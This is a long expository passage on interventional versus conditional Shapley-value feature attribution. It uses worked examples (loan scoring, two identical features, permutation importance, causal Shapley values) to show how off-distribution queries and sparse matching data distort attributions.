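# Unrealistic inputs and sparse data in interventional and conditional feature attribution

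## Two ways to remove a feature from a prediction

Feature attribution explains a single output of a machine-learning model by assigning each feature (input variable) a number for how much it contributed to that output. Analysts use it when a model is too complicated to interpret directly, as neural networks and large collections of decision trees usually are. Much of the field is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint profit, and on SHAP, a method and open-source package built around that rule, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017).

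Suppose a bank scores loan applications with a model that uses three features: income, age and years in the current job. The average applicant gets a predicted repayment probability of 0.80, and one applicant, aged 24, gets 0.50. Feature attribution splits the gap of −0.30 among the three features, perhaps −0.20 for income, −0.02 for age and −0.08 for years in the job. The applicant's feature values are the explained input, which many papers call the "explicand". *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar example, in which people who were denied a loan may want to know why, and what they would have to change to get it.

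Most models need a value for every feature, so we can't simply hide an applicant's income and see how the score changes. Entering zero doesn't hide the income, because zero describes a person with no income, which is strong information. A second model trained without income can produce a score, and some early methods trained such a model for every subset of the features. But Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, object that these models are unrelated to the one the bank uses, and that training so many of them takes a lot of computation.

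The missing values therefore have to be filled in. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) counted 26 explanation methods that work by simulating the removal of features in *Explaining by Removing*. Their replacements range from zeros and blurred pixels to random draws from several distributions. Attributions based on the Shapley value mostly use one of two kinds of random draw, which can give different answers when the features depend on one another.

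### Averaging over orderings

The Shapley value needs one ingredient, a value function $v(S)$, which says what the model outputs when only the features in the set $S$ are known. In the original setting the features are people. Chen and colleagues, in their survey, imagine a company whose profit on a given day depends on which employees turn up, and the problem is to pay each employee a fair share. Write $N$ for the set of all $n$ players, or features. The share of feature $i$ is

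$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The term in square brackets is the amount that $i$ adds when the features in $S$ are already known. The features can be revealed one at a time in $n!$ orders, and the fraction in front is the share of those orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. The formula therefore gives the average change in $v$ when feature $i$ is revealed, taken over all orders.

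With the bank's three features there are six orders. Income comes first in two, last in two, and second in two, once after age and once after years in the job. Income's Shapley value is therefore one third of what it adds when nothing else is known, one third of what it adds when everything else is known, and one sixth of what it adds in each of the two cases in between. As Lundberg and Lee point out, the order matters when the model is non-linear or the features are dependent, and averaging over all orders avoids picking one. The number of feature sets doubles with every extra feature, so practical software samples the orders or uses shortcuts that work for particular types of model.

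Four axioms single out this rule, and no other rule satisfies all of them:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to $v(N)-v(\emptyset)$, the difference between knowing everything and knowing nothing.
- Unused feature (the literature usually says "dummy"): a feature that never changes $v$ gets zero.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every set get the same share.
- Linearity: if a value function is a weighted sum of two others, so are its shares.

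### What the model outputs when only some features are known

The formula does not define $v$ for a machine-learning model, and three choices are common. Let $f$ be the model, $x$ the input being explained, $x_S$ its values for the known features, and $\bar S$ the set of unknown features.

Baseline attribution fills the gaps from one fixed reference input $x'$:

$$v(S)=f(x_S,\,x'_{\bar S})$$

This takes little compute and is exact, but it requires choosing a reference. Chen and colleagues' survey shows how much the attributions can depend on that choice. Their example is a linear model with height, weight and sex as features, and a baseline of all zeros. If the data code men as 0, a man's sex gets an attribution of 0. If men are coded as 1 instead, and the model is adjusted so that every prediction stays the same, the attribution becomes −10.

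Interventional attribution fills the gaps with values drawn without regard to the known features. With $X$ standing for a random draw from the data,

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,\,X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

In practice, one takes a set of training rows, replaces the known features in every row with the applicant's values, runs the model on each row and averages the predictions. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, proved that the resulting attributions equal the average of the baseline attributions computed with each row as the baseline. Because the unknown features' values come from the same row, they keep their relations to one another and lose only their relation to the known features.

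Conditional attribution fills the gaps with values that occur together with the known ones:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

The conditional method keeps only the rows that share the applicant's known values and averages the model's output over them. If the known feature is the applicant's age, 24, it uses other 24-year-olds. The interventional method takes applicants of all ages and sets their age to 24, including those who have spent thirty years in the same job. This produces off-distribution inputs, which are combinations of values that occur rarely or never. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) gives the example of a driving licence held by someone under 16. The conditional method avoids such inputs but can run short of rows, because few training examples may share several exact values with the applicant.

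When the features are independent, knowing some of them says nothing about the rest, and the interventional and conditional formulas coincide.

### The names

Writers use "marginal" and related words inconsistently for these two methods. "Marginal" usually means interventional, because the replacement values come from the marginal distribution, the distribution of the unknown features by themselves. Rozenfeld uses the word this way, as do Sarpong and Commey (2026), who write "marginal (interventional)" in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. But to "marginalise" a feature just means to average over its possible values, under any distribution. Covert and colleagues speak of "marginalizing out features using their conditional distribution", which is the conditional method, and they use the label "marginalize" for both kinds in their table of methods. In game theory, a player's marginal contribution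 is the difference $v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)$, for any $v$. In a figure caption in their 2022 survey, Chen and colleagues mistakenly apply "marginal" to the procedure of keeping only exactly matching rows, which they call conditional in the text.

Other papers call the conditional method "observational". The terms "on-manifold" for conditional and "off-manifold" for interventional come from treating realistic inputs as a surface inside the space of all possible inputs. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues use "off-manifold" in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, and *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) uses both terms. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) call the interventional method "random baseline" in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. Another method draws each unknown feature separately from its own distribution, so the unknown features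 lose their relations to one another as well as to the known ones. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) calls this method "joint-marginal" and warns that it makes the problem of unrealistic inputs worse.

"Interventional" has a second meaning. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Sijben and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method that accounts for causal relationships between features, and distinguished it from both marginal and conditional Shapley values. The documentation for shapr, a software package for computing Shapley values, describes this causal method as drawing from the "interventional conditional distribution". From here on, "interventional" means filling the unknown features without regard to the known ones, and "conditional" means filling them with values that occur together with the known ones, whatever terms a cited work uses.

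### Two features that are always equal

The smallest example in which the methods give different results comes from *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019). Its two binary features are always equal, with (0,0) making up half the data and (1,1) the other half. The model is $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$, so it ignores the second feature. The input to be explained is (1,1), for which the model outputs 1. The average output is 0.5, so the methods must divide the difference of 0.5 between the two features.

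| Known features | Interventional $v$ | Conditional $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $x_1$ only | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ only | 0.5 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The columns differ only in the row where just $x_2=1$ is known. The interventional calculation draws $x_1$ independently of $x_2$, so $x_1$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and the average output is 0.5. In the conditional calculation, $x_2=1$ implies $x_1=1$, so the output is always 1.

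With two features, there are only two orders to average over. In the interventional column, if $x_1$ comes first, it raises $v$ from 0.5 to 1, and $x_2$ then adds nothing. If $x_2$ comes first, it adds nothing, and $x_1$ again adds 0.5. The attributions are therefore 0.5 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. In the conditional column, whichever feature comes first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.25.

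Baseline attribution gives (1, 0) if the reference input is (0, 0), and (0, 0) if the reference is (1, 1), because the reference is then the same as the input being explained and there is no difference to attribute. The average of the two is (0.5, 0), which matches the interventional answer, as expected.

Both answers have a drawback. The interventional calculation ran the model on two inputs that never occur, (1,0) for the second row of the table and (0,1) for the third. That is harmless here because the formula for $f$ is known for every input, but a model trained on these data would be fitted only to (0,0) and (1,1), so the data would not determine its output on the other two. The model $f=x_2$ fits the same data perfectly, yet the interventional attributions of the two features are swapped. The conditional attributions stay at 0.25 each because they depend only on the model's output for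 inputs that occur. However, this means $x_2$ gets 0.25 even when the model is $f=x_1$, which does not use it.

Partial correlation produces the same effect in a milder form. For a linear model, interventional attribution gives each feature its coefficient times its distance from the mean, and correlation does not enter. Rozenfeld works out the conditional case for $f=\beta_0+\beta_1x_1+\beta_2x_2$, where both features have mean 0 and variance 1 and their correlation is $\rho$:

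$$\phi_1=\beta_1x_1+\frac{\rho}{2}\,(\beta_2x_1-\beta_1x_2)$$

Set $\beta_1$ to zero, so that the model ignores $x_1$, and the feature still receives $\rho\beta_2x_1/2$. The stronger the correlation, the larger the credit.

This looks like a plain breach of the unused-feature axiom, and whether it is one depends on what the axiom refers to. The four axioms are statements about $v$. In the conditional column of the table, revealing $x_2$ first does change $v$, so as far as the game is concerned $x_2$ is a contributing player and the axiom holds. Sundararajan and Najmi restate the axioms for the model $f$ instead: a feature whose value never changes the model's output must get zero. Interventional attribution passes that version and conditional attribution fails it. They think the failure can do harm. An auditor may require that a model take no account of some feature, and the model may comply,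 yet conditional attribution can still give the feature a sizeable number and lead the auditor to think otherwise. Chen and colleagues see a use in the same behaviour, because a bank's model that leaves out a sensitive feature may still lean on it through correlated ones, and conditional attribution can bring that to light. (They add that a simple correlation analysis could do so too.)

Both methods can give unequal attributions to two features that the model treats alike. Sundararajan and Najmi take $f=x_1+x_2$ with independent features that can each be 1 or 2, where the first is 2 with probability $p$ and the second with probability $q$. For the input (2,2) the attributions are $1-p$ and $1-q$, which differ when $p \neq q$. Sundararajan and Najmi count this as a violation of symmetry with respect to the model. Janzing and colleagues disagree, arguing that a value further from its average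 contributes more to an unusual output. Their reading seems better if the aim is to explain a departure from the average.

### How the dispute began

Lloyd Shapley published his rule in 1953. Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko later applied it to individual predictions. In 2009 they trained a separate model for each subset of features, and in 2010 they used a single model and drew the missing values uniformly from each feature's range. In 2016 Datta, Sen and Zick drew each feature from its own observed distribution instead.

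Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper made the approach popular and also led to the disagreement. They defined $v$ as a conditional expectation. Since that is hard to compute, they simplified by assuming that the features are independent, which turns the conditional formula into the interventional one. Much of SHAP's computation was therefore interventional, even though the theory behind it was conditional.

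In 2019 researchers began to distinguish the two. Aas, Jullum and Løland kept the conditional definition and looked for better approximations to the conditional expectation when features are dependent. Sundararajan and Najmi, in a paper first circulated that August, showed that this definition can give credit to features the model does not use. In October Janzing and colleagues argued that the shortcut was right and the definition wrong, so attempts to "improve" SHAP by estimating conditional expectations more accurately were misguided. Their argument is causal, which explains the name "interventional". They distinguish the applicant's real age from the number that someone types into the program. Changing the typed number doesn't change the other typed numbers, so the remaining inputs should come from their ordinary distribution. This requires no knowledge of how age affects job tenure in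 the world, only that the inputs cause the output.

Defenders of conditional attribution such as Covert and colleagues argue that averaging over the conditional distribution is the only way to remove features that is consistent with the standard axioms of probability. Rozenfeld objects on causal grounds. He shows that for two features, the conditional attributions are the average of two causal accounts, one in which the first feature causes the second and one in which the second causes the first. He concludes that the method treats correlation as causation and is unsound, but this follows only if an attribution is meant to identify what caused the model's output. Chen and colleagues had already proposed in 2020 that the right choice depends on the question. They favored interventional attribution for describing a particular model, as with the refused loan applicant, and conditional attribution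 for learning about the data, as when biologists want to know which genes carry information about a drug response.

According to *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026), most of the commonly used packages, including SHAP, use the interventional approach. Convenience is probably a major reason. The interventional calculation needs only a set of rows to draw from, whereas the conditional one needs an estimate of how the unknown features depend on the known ones, for every subset of features that might be known.

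## What theory shows about querying a model on unrealistic inputs

Interventional attribution splices inputs by joining the applicant's known values to another person's values for the remaining features. In the bank example, only two of the eight possible sets of known features need no splicing. If no features are known, the other people's rows stay as they are, and if all are known, the input is the applicant's own row. The terms for these two sets, $v(\emptyset)$ and $v(N)$, have only $1/n$ of the total weight in the Shapley formula for $n$ features. The share of weight on predictions for spliced inputs therefore grows with the number of features, reaching 99% for a model with 100 features.

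Splicing does no harm when the features are independent, because any age can then go with any job tenure. Over many explained inputs, the spliced rows follow the distribution $p(x_S)\,p(x_{\bar S})$, while real rows follow $p(x_S,x_{\bar S})$, and the two are the same only if the known features are independent of the unknown ones. A weak correlation makes some combinations slightly too common in the spliced rows. But if two normally distributed features have the same variance and a correlation of 0.9, the typical gap between them is about three times as large in spliced rows as in real ones. Sometimes the spliced combination is impossible. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the example of a model that uses both gender and pregnancy status. Shuffling pregnancy status among the rows means querying the model about pregnant men as often as pregnant women.

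### Accuracy does not fix the attributions

The example of two features that are always equal shows what can go wrong. There the model was $f=x_1$, the explained input was (1,1), and the interventional attributions were 0.5 and 0. Now swap in a different model:

$$h(x_1,x_2)=x_1+10\,(x_1-x_2)$$

Every real input has $x_1=x_2$, so the second term is zero and $h$ makes the same predictions as $f$ on any real test data. On the spliced inputs (1,0) and (0,1), $h$ outputs 11 and −10, while $f$ outputs 1 and 0, respectively.

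| Known features | Interventional $v$ for $f$ | Interventional $v$ for $h$ |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $x_1$ only | 1 | 6 |
| $x_2$ only | 0.5 | −4.5 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The 6 is the average of $h(1,1)=1$ and $h(1,0)=11$, and the −4.5 is the average of 1 and −10. In either order, revealing $x_1$ raises $v$ by 5.5 and revealing $x_2$ lowers it by 5, so the interventional attributions for $h$ are 5.5 and −5.

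If we replace the 10 with any other number $c$, the model still fits the data perfectly, and the interventional attributions become $(1+c)/2$ and $-c/2$. By choosing $c$, we can produce any two numbers that add up to 0.5. Because of the efficiency axiom, the real data determine this sum, but they do not determine how it is split. The conditional attributions are 0.25 each for every $c$.

The data don't determine $c$, so in practice the training method does. A penalty on large coefficients, for instance, would favor $c=-\tfrac12$, which makes the model the average of the two features. Ordinary training would be unlikely to produce $c=10$. The example proves that accuracy can't rule out such a model, but it isn't evidence of how badly the models people actually train behave between the data points.

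### Permuting correlated features

Hooker and Mentch had studied that question a few months before Janzing and colleagues published their example. They examined permutation importance, which Leo Breiman introduced in 2001 along with random forests. To compute it, one shuffles a single column of the data and measures how much the model's error rises. Permutation importance scores a feature over the whole dataset, whereas a Shapley attribution concerns one prediction, but both query the model on spliced inputs. A row with one shuffled value has the same form as the inputs that interventional attribution uses when every feature but one is known.

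Researchers had noticed since at least 2007 that permutation importance in random forests tends to favor correlated features. Hooker and Mentch set out to explain why, using simulated data for which they knew the right answer:

$$y=x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4+x_5+0\,x_6+0.5\,x_7+0.8\,x_8+1.2\,x_9+1.5\,x_{10}+\varepsilon$$

Each feature was uniform between 0 and 1, and the noise $\varepsilon$ had a standard deviation of only 0.1. All the features were independent except $x_1$ and $x_2$, which had a correlation parameter of either 0 or 0.9. The simulation generated 2,000 observations, trained a random forest, a small neural network and a linear model, ranked the features by permutation importance, and repeated the procedure 50 times.

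With no correlation, all three models ranked the features in the order of their coefficients. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) reran this test case with the same three types of model and also found that the estimates matched the true values when the correlation was zero. At a correlation of 0.9, the linear model's ranking stayed the same. The forest and the network ranked $x_1$ and $x_2$ above $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$, which have the same coefficient, and often above $x_9$, whose coefficient is 20% larger.

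In a second simulation, Hooker and Mentch lowered the coefficients of $x_1$ and $x_2$ to 0.8 and varied the sample size from 100 to 5,000. With small samples, any correlation made the pair look more important than $x_3$ to $x_5$. Larger samples eliminated this error when the correlation was weak but only reduced it when the correlation was strong. In the strong case, the pair's average rank (counting up from the least important feature) never fell below 5, although the coefficients imply a rank of 4.

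Their explanation is extrapolation, which is easiest to see with two features, where $y=x_1+\varepsilon$ and $x_2$ has no effect. If the features have a correlation of 0.9, the data lie along the diagonal of a square. Shuffling $x_2$ fills the whole square, including the corner where $x_1$ is high and $x_2$ is low, which has hardly any training data. A random forest averages many decision trees, each of which divides the square into rectangles and predicts the mean training outcome within each one. The rectangle covering the empty corner must extend far enough to include some data. In some trees it extends up to the rows where both features are high, and the prediction is about right. In others it extends sideways to the rows where both are low, and the prediction is far too low. Because the forest averages these trees, its output drops when $x_2$ drops, and $x_2$ looks important.

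Hooker and Mentch trained 100 neural networks on this problem and found that predictions varied much more between networks away from the data than near it. The empty corners mostly add noise to a network's predictions, whereas they bias a forest's predictions in a predictable direction. Either noise or bias can inflate a permutation score.

Hooker and Mentch recommend replacing the shuffled values with values that fit the row's other features, or training a new model without the feature. Both alternatives avoid querying the model in regions without data, but they measure something different from permutation. For a linear model with coefficient $\beta_j$, the expected permutation score is $2\beta_j^2\sum_i(x_{ij}-\bar x_j)^2$, summed over rows $i$. The alternatives replace the distance from the mean, $x_{ij}-\bar x_j$, with $\delta_{ij}$, the part of the feature that the other features can't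 predict. Training without the feature also removes the factor of 2. As two features become more alike, their $\delta$ values shrink and both alternative scores approach zero, however large the coefficients are.

This makes their real-data example hard to interpret. In a forest that predicted hourly bike rentals from 14 features, temperature ranked high on the standard permutation score but quite low when they shuffled it and then retrained the forest. Part of that drop may come from removing an extrapolation error, and part is probably because the season and the other weather readings can substitute for temperature once the forest is retrained.

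Whether a high score for $x_2$ is an error depends on what the score is meant to describe. Hooker and Mentch judge the scores against the equation that generated the data, and by that standard a high score is wrong. But it is correct as a description of the forest, which does respond to $x_2$ in the empty corner.

### The case for setting the inputs freely

Janzing and colleagues base their defence of interventional attribution on this distinction. They hold that 5.5 and −5 are the right attributions for $h$. The function multiplies out to $11x_1-10x_2$, and changing one input while holding the other fixed produces exactly those effects.

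Their argument starts from an ordinary problem in causal inference. Suppose a hidden factor influences $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$, and all three influence an outcome $Y$. If we observe that $X_1$ is high, we learn something about the hidden factor, and so about $X_2$ and $X_3$ too. The conditional expectation $\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X_1=x_1]$ therefore mixes the effect of $X_1$ with the effects of the other two. To isolate $X_1$ we have to set it ourselves, which Judea Pearl's notation writes as $do(X_1=x_1)$. Setting it tells us nothing about the hidden factor, so $X_2$ and $X_3$ keep their usual joint distribution:

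$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid do(X_1=x_1)]=\int \mathbb{E}[Y\mid x_1,x_2,x_3]\;p(x_2,x_3)\,dx_2\,dx_3$$

Janzing and colleagues then apply this to the model itself. Because the numbers typed into a program don't influence one another, the same reasoning gives

$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid do(X_S=x_S)]=\mathbb{E}[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})]$$

where $Y$ is now the program's output. The right-hand side is the interventional value function. Splicing, on this view, is how one carries out an experiment on a piece of software, and the fact that no real person matches the spliced row is no more of an objection than the fact that no patient in the wild is ever assigned a treatment by coin toss.

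Besides guaranteeing that an unused feature gets zero, impossible queries can show how a model behaves when its inputs are corrupted. Conditional attribution gives $f$ and $h$ the same numbers, but if a single typing error made $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ, $f$ would still give a sensible output while $h$ would give 11 or −10. Janzing and colleagues open their paper with image classifiers that fail badly after alterations that look minor to a human. Anyone checking a model for such weaknesses has good reason to go beyond realistic inputs.

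They add some numerical evidence, which is weaker than the argument. They took linear models and compared both kinds of attribution with each feature's coefficient times its distance from the mean, which they treated as the feature's true contribution. One set of tests used simulated data with three or ten normally distributed features. Another used smartphone motion recordings. They picked four features at random, fitted a linear model that predicted one from the other three, and repeated this 1,000 times. They report that the interventional attributions were more accurate, especially for features with a coefficient of zero. But in a linear model, the value they used as the true contribution is the interventional attribution. The tests therefore measure how far the conditional attributions are from the interventional ones, and can't show which of them is the right target.

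The causal argument is valid if a feature's contribution means the effect of setting that input on the function's output, but it doesn't establish that the function's behavior on impossible inputs belongs in the explanation of a possible one. The difference between (0.5, 0) for $f$ and (5.5, −5) for $h$ comes entirely from the inputs (1,0) and (0,1). If the explained input (1,1) were a loan applicant, she would conclude from the −5 that her second feature counted heavily against her. But no applicant has ever had the same first feature and a different second one, and the bank's decisions would be the same under either model. She also couldn't tell from the −5 that it depends on such inputs.

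So the purpose matters. If somebody could actually feed the model such a combination, through an error, an attack or a change in the population, then its output there is worth knowing. If nobody could, the output is an accident of training. Interventional attribution averages both kinds of query together. (Limiting the queries to realistic inputs is one proposed way out.)

### Intervening on the world

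Entering a different temperature into a program changes only that input, whereas a change in the actual weather also affects humidity and the number of cyclists. Several methods use Pearl's notation for this second kind of intervention, and their results can differ from those of interventional attribution even though both are described as intervening.

Gao and Zhao (2024), in *Counterfactual explainability of black-box prediction models*, show why one might want unrealistic inputs, using another example with two equal features. One YouTube channel makes videos and another uploads copies, so the two inputs to a model of revenue are always the same. If we have only the data, splitting the credit equally looks fair. Once we know which channel is the copycat, most people would give all the credit to the original. We can't identify the original from the joint distribution of the two features.

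*Causal Shapley Values* uses the value function

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)]$$

which looks just like the formula of Janzing and colleagues. The difference is that the $do$ now acts on the features in the world, so the remaining features respond to it wherever there is a causal link. In an example with two features, the model is $f=\beta x_2$, which ignores $x_1$, and the average value of $X_2$ given $x_1$ is $\alpha x_1$. The same data could come from four different causal arrangements. The table gives the credit that $x_1$ receives under each, with the rest going to $x_2$.

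| How the features are related | Interventional | Conditional | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ causes $x_2$ | 0 | $\tfrac12\alpha\beta x_1$ | $\tfrac12\alpha\beta x_1$ |
| $x_2$ causes $x_1$ | 0 | $\tfrac12\alpha\beta x_1$ | 0 |
| a hidden factor causes both | 0 | $\tfrac12\alpha\beta x_1$ | 0 |
| each influences the other | 0 | $\tfrac12\alpha\beta x_1$ | $\tfrac12\alpha\beta x_1$ |

Interventional attribution counts only direct effects on the model's output. Conditional attribution gives credit for any correlation, whatever its source. Causal Shapley values give $x_1$ credit only where changing it would have changed $x_2$.

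The practical example in *Causal Shapley Values* is a model of daily bike rentals in Washington. The temperature was about 13°C on both October 10 and December 3, 2012, and the model predicted 6,117 rentals for the first day and 6,241 for the second. Interventional attribution credits both predictions almost entirely to temperature, so its explanations for the two days are nearly the same. But 13°C is cool for early October and warm for December. The causal version also gives some credit to the season, so its explanations differ. The paper argues that this fits how people explain things, citing psychological research on what people treat as normal, but it contains no test with users.

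World interventions can still produce unrealistic inputs. If $x_2$ is a copy of $x_1$ in the example of $h$, setting $x_1$ to 1 also makes $x_2$ equal to 1, which is a realistic input. But setting $x_2$ to 1 doesn't change $x_1$, which is still 0 half of the time, so the calculation includes $h(0,1)=-10$. The causal Shapley values are 3 and −2.5 for $h$ but 0.5 and 0 for $f$, so two models that agree on all real data can get different attributions even when the causal graph is known and correct. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* raises the related objection that forcing an effect to take its observed value without the cause that may have produced it is not a coherent way to measure what the effect contributes.

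One can avoid this in the example by revealing causes before their effects. If $x_1$ always comes first, the attributions for $h$ are 0.5 and 0, the same as for $f$. This gives up the symmetry axiom. *Causal Shapley Values* illustrates a possible drawback with a network that outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent binary features is 1. When the output is 1, each feature gets 0.25. If the analyst declares that the first feature precedes the second, the attributions change to 0 and 0.5, even if the causal effect has zero strength.

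In *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (February 2026), Witter, Parafita and colleagues use a nearly identical value function, $\mathbb{E}[Y\mid do(X_S=x_S)]$, in which $Y$ is an outcome in a causal model of the world, such as a patient's pain. Their contribution is mainly computational. If $X_1$ affects the outcome only through $X_3$, then setting both has the same effect as setting $X_3$ alone, and the software needs to compute it only once. The number of distinct cases ranges from the number of features to the number of feature sets, depending on the causal graph. They also prove that if the data and the graph determine the effect of setting each feature alone, they also determine the effect of setting any combination. With 20 features, an analyst can therefore check 20 interventions rather than about a million.

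Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, start from a case where conditioning misleads. A patient takes a blood glucose test for diabetes but has eaten breakfast first. In their simulation,

$$\text{glucose}=85+0.4\times\text{carbohydrates}+40\times\text{diabetes}+\text{noise}$$

where diabetes is 1 or 0. A reading of 125 suggests diabetes in someone who hasn't eaten. After a carbohydrate intake of 100 it is just what a healthy person would show. Among people with the same reading, then, those who ate more are less likely to be diabetic, and conditional Shapley values for the probability of diabetes give carbohydrates a negative score. A reader could easily conclude that a big breakfast protects against diabetes.

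In cc-Shapley, the feature under study is observed as usual, while the other known features are set by intervention. A glucose reading set this way carries no information about breakfast or diabetes, so carbohydrates get a score of zero. Do-Shapley values, which require setting every feature, would also give glucose a score of zero, because neither breakfast nor blood glucose causes diabetes in this example. Martin and Haufe count the zero for glucose as a failure, since glucose is what the test is meant to measure.

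Which score is better depends on what one wants to explain, though. A good diabetes model should lower its estimate when the input shows that the patient has eaten, so a negative score for carbohydrates describes such a model correctly. A score of zero is better if the question is about diabetes itself.

All of these methods need causal knowledge that the data can't supply. *Causal Shapley Values* requires the least, namely a partial order of causes and effects and, for features on the same level, a judgment about whether they influence each other or share a hidden cause. Janzing and colleagues' version doesn't need this knowledge because it considers only how the inputs affect the model's output, not how the features affect one another in the world.

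### What an attribution reveals about changing a feature

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that interventional attribution can fail to answer the question well even if the question is about the model alone. In particular, it can fail to tell us what happens to the output if a feature goes up or down.

Their theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A complete method satisfies the efficiency axiom, so its attributions add up to $f(x)-\mathbb{E}[f(X)]$. Linearity here is narrower than the usual axiom and requires only that, if the model is a sum of functions, one per feature, each feature's attribution is the same as if its function were the whole model. Interventional Shapley values have both properties. So does integrated gradients, a popular method for neural networks that adds up the model's slope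 along a straight line from a reference input to the explained one.

Two further conditions apply. First, the distribution that supplies the replacement values must put some probability outside the neighborhood we want to study, which is the region around the explained input where we want to know the model's behavior. A single training example outside it is enough. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behavior inside the neighborhood with a simple piecewise linear function outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition, but linear models do not.

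The core of the proof is short. Take a model that depends on only one feature, $x_j$. The two properties together force the attribution to be

$$\phi_j=f(x_j)-\mathbb{E}[f(X_j)]$$

The first term is the model's output at the explained input. The second is its average output over the whole distribution, which we can set to any value by changing the model outside the neighborhood. So $\phi_j$ can take any value, whatever the model does inside the neighborhood. Suppose the feature's value is 0.1 and two models both output 0.1 there, but within the neighborhood one rises as the feature increases and the other falls. If we adjust both models outside the neighborhood so that each has an average output of 0.1, both get an attribution of zero. If we make the average −4.9 instead, both get 5.

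Bilodeau and colleagues consider a user who sees only the attribution and has to decide whether the model is rising or falling. They measure success by the chance of a correct answer for the worst-case rising model and for the worst-case falling model. A coin toss scores 0.5 on both, for a total of 1, and they prove that no rule based on the attribution can have a higher total. The same holds for deciding whether the model responds to the feature at all. They mention a study of eligibility rules for cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that a rule had no effect on patient survival, an inference that isn't safe in general.

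This is a worst-case result, so attributions are not guaranteed to beat a coin toss, though they might still work well for a particular class of models. However, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that even in one very simple family of curves, $ax^n-x$ with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution, the attribution at $x=1$ has the wrong sign for at least a quarter of the models, under a mild condition on the data. They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. To find the true answer, they moved one feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded the output. Interventional Shapley values and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Simpler methods that use only the model's behavior near the explained input, such as its gradient, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but on images every method was close to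 guessing.

This happens because interventional and conditional attribution both compare the explained input with an average over the whole population, not because of unrealistic inputs. The proof works with a single feature, so no inputs are spliced together, and the distant parts of the model that distort the attribution can lie where real data are plentiful. Conditional attribution is not linear in the theorem's sense, because it can give credit to an unused feature, but with independent features it is the same as interventional attribution, and the same construction makes it fail. Comparing with the population average can help someone who asks why her score is below average, but it does not show whether a higher income would raise her score.

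To answer that second question, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest simply changing the feature and running the model. They calculate how many runs a user needs to find out whether a 5% change in the values of ten features can move the output by more than 1%. If the model's output never changes faster than its inputs, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect such a response more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features varied together.

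## What theory shows about conditional credit when data are sparse

Conditional attribution avoids spliced inputs, but it depends on finding enough people who share the explained input's known values. The most direct way is to look for exact matches in the training data, which Sundararajan and Najmi wrote out as a procedure:

1. Average the model's output over all the training rows.
2. Choose an order in which to reveal the features.
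3. Reveal the first feature, delete every row that has a different value for it, and average the output again. The change in the average is that feature's contribution.
4. Reveal the next feature, delete the rows that don't match on it either, and continue until every feature is known.
5. Repeat for the other orders, and average each feature's contributions.

For the loan applicant, one order might begin with her age, which leaves only the 24-year-olds. Revealing her years in the job next leaves those who have been in their jobs as long as she has. Revealing her income then probably leaves only her. The number of matching rows can only fall, but it never reaches zero because her own row always matches.

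Even with coarse features, few matching rows remain after several features are revealed. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 rows, and each feature is an independent yes-or-no question that splits people evenly. Each revealed feature removes about half of the remaining rows, so after 13 features only about one row is left besides the explained input. Once only the explained input remains, the average equals the model's output for it, and any feature revealed later contributes nothing.

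### Equal credit for every feature

Numerical features are worse, because two people rarely have exactly the same income or blood pressure. Suppose every value of the explained input is unique in the data. Whichever feature comes first then deletes all the other rows, so it gets the whole difference between $f(x)$ and the average output $\bar f$, and the remaining features get nothing. Each of the $d$ features comes first in $1/d$ of the orders, so

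$$\phi_i=\frac{f(x)-\bar f}{d}$$

for every feature. The model affects the total but not how it is split. If the applicant's three values were all unique, her gap of −0.30 would become −0.10 for income, −0.10 for age and −0.10 for years in the job, even if the bank's model used nothing but income.

A single unique value is enough to distort the other attributions. If an analyst includes a customer number that the model ignores, revealing it still leaves only the applicant's row, so it gets credit for whatever part of the gap the earlier features haven't explained. When the model adds up separate effects of independent features, and each of those features has plenty of matching rows, the customer number gets credit for half of the gap and every other feature loses half of its credit. A sensible analyst would leave out a customer number, but an income recorded to the dollar has much the same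 effect.

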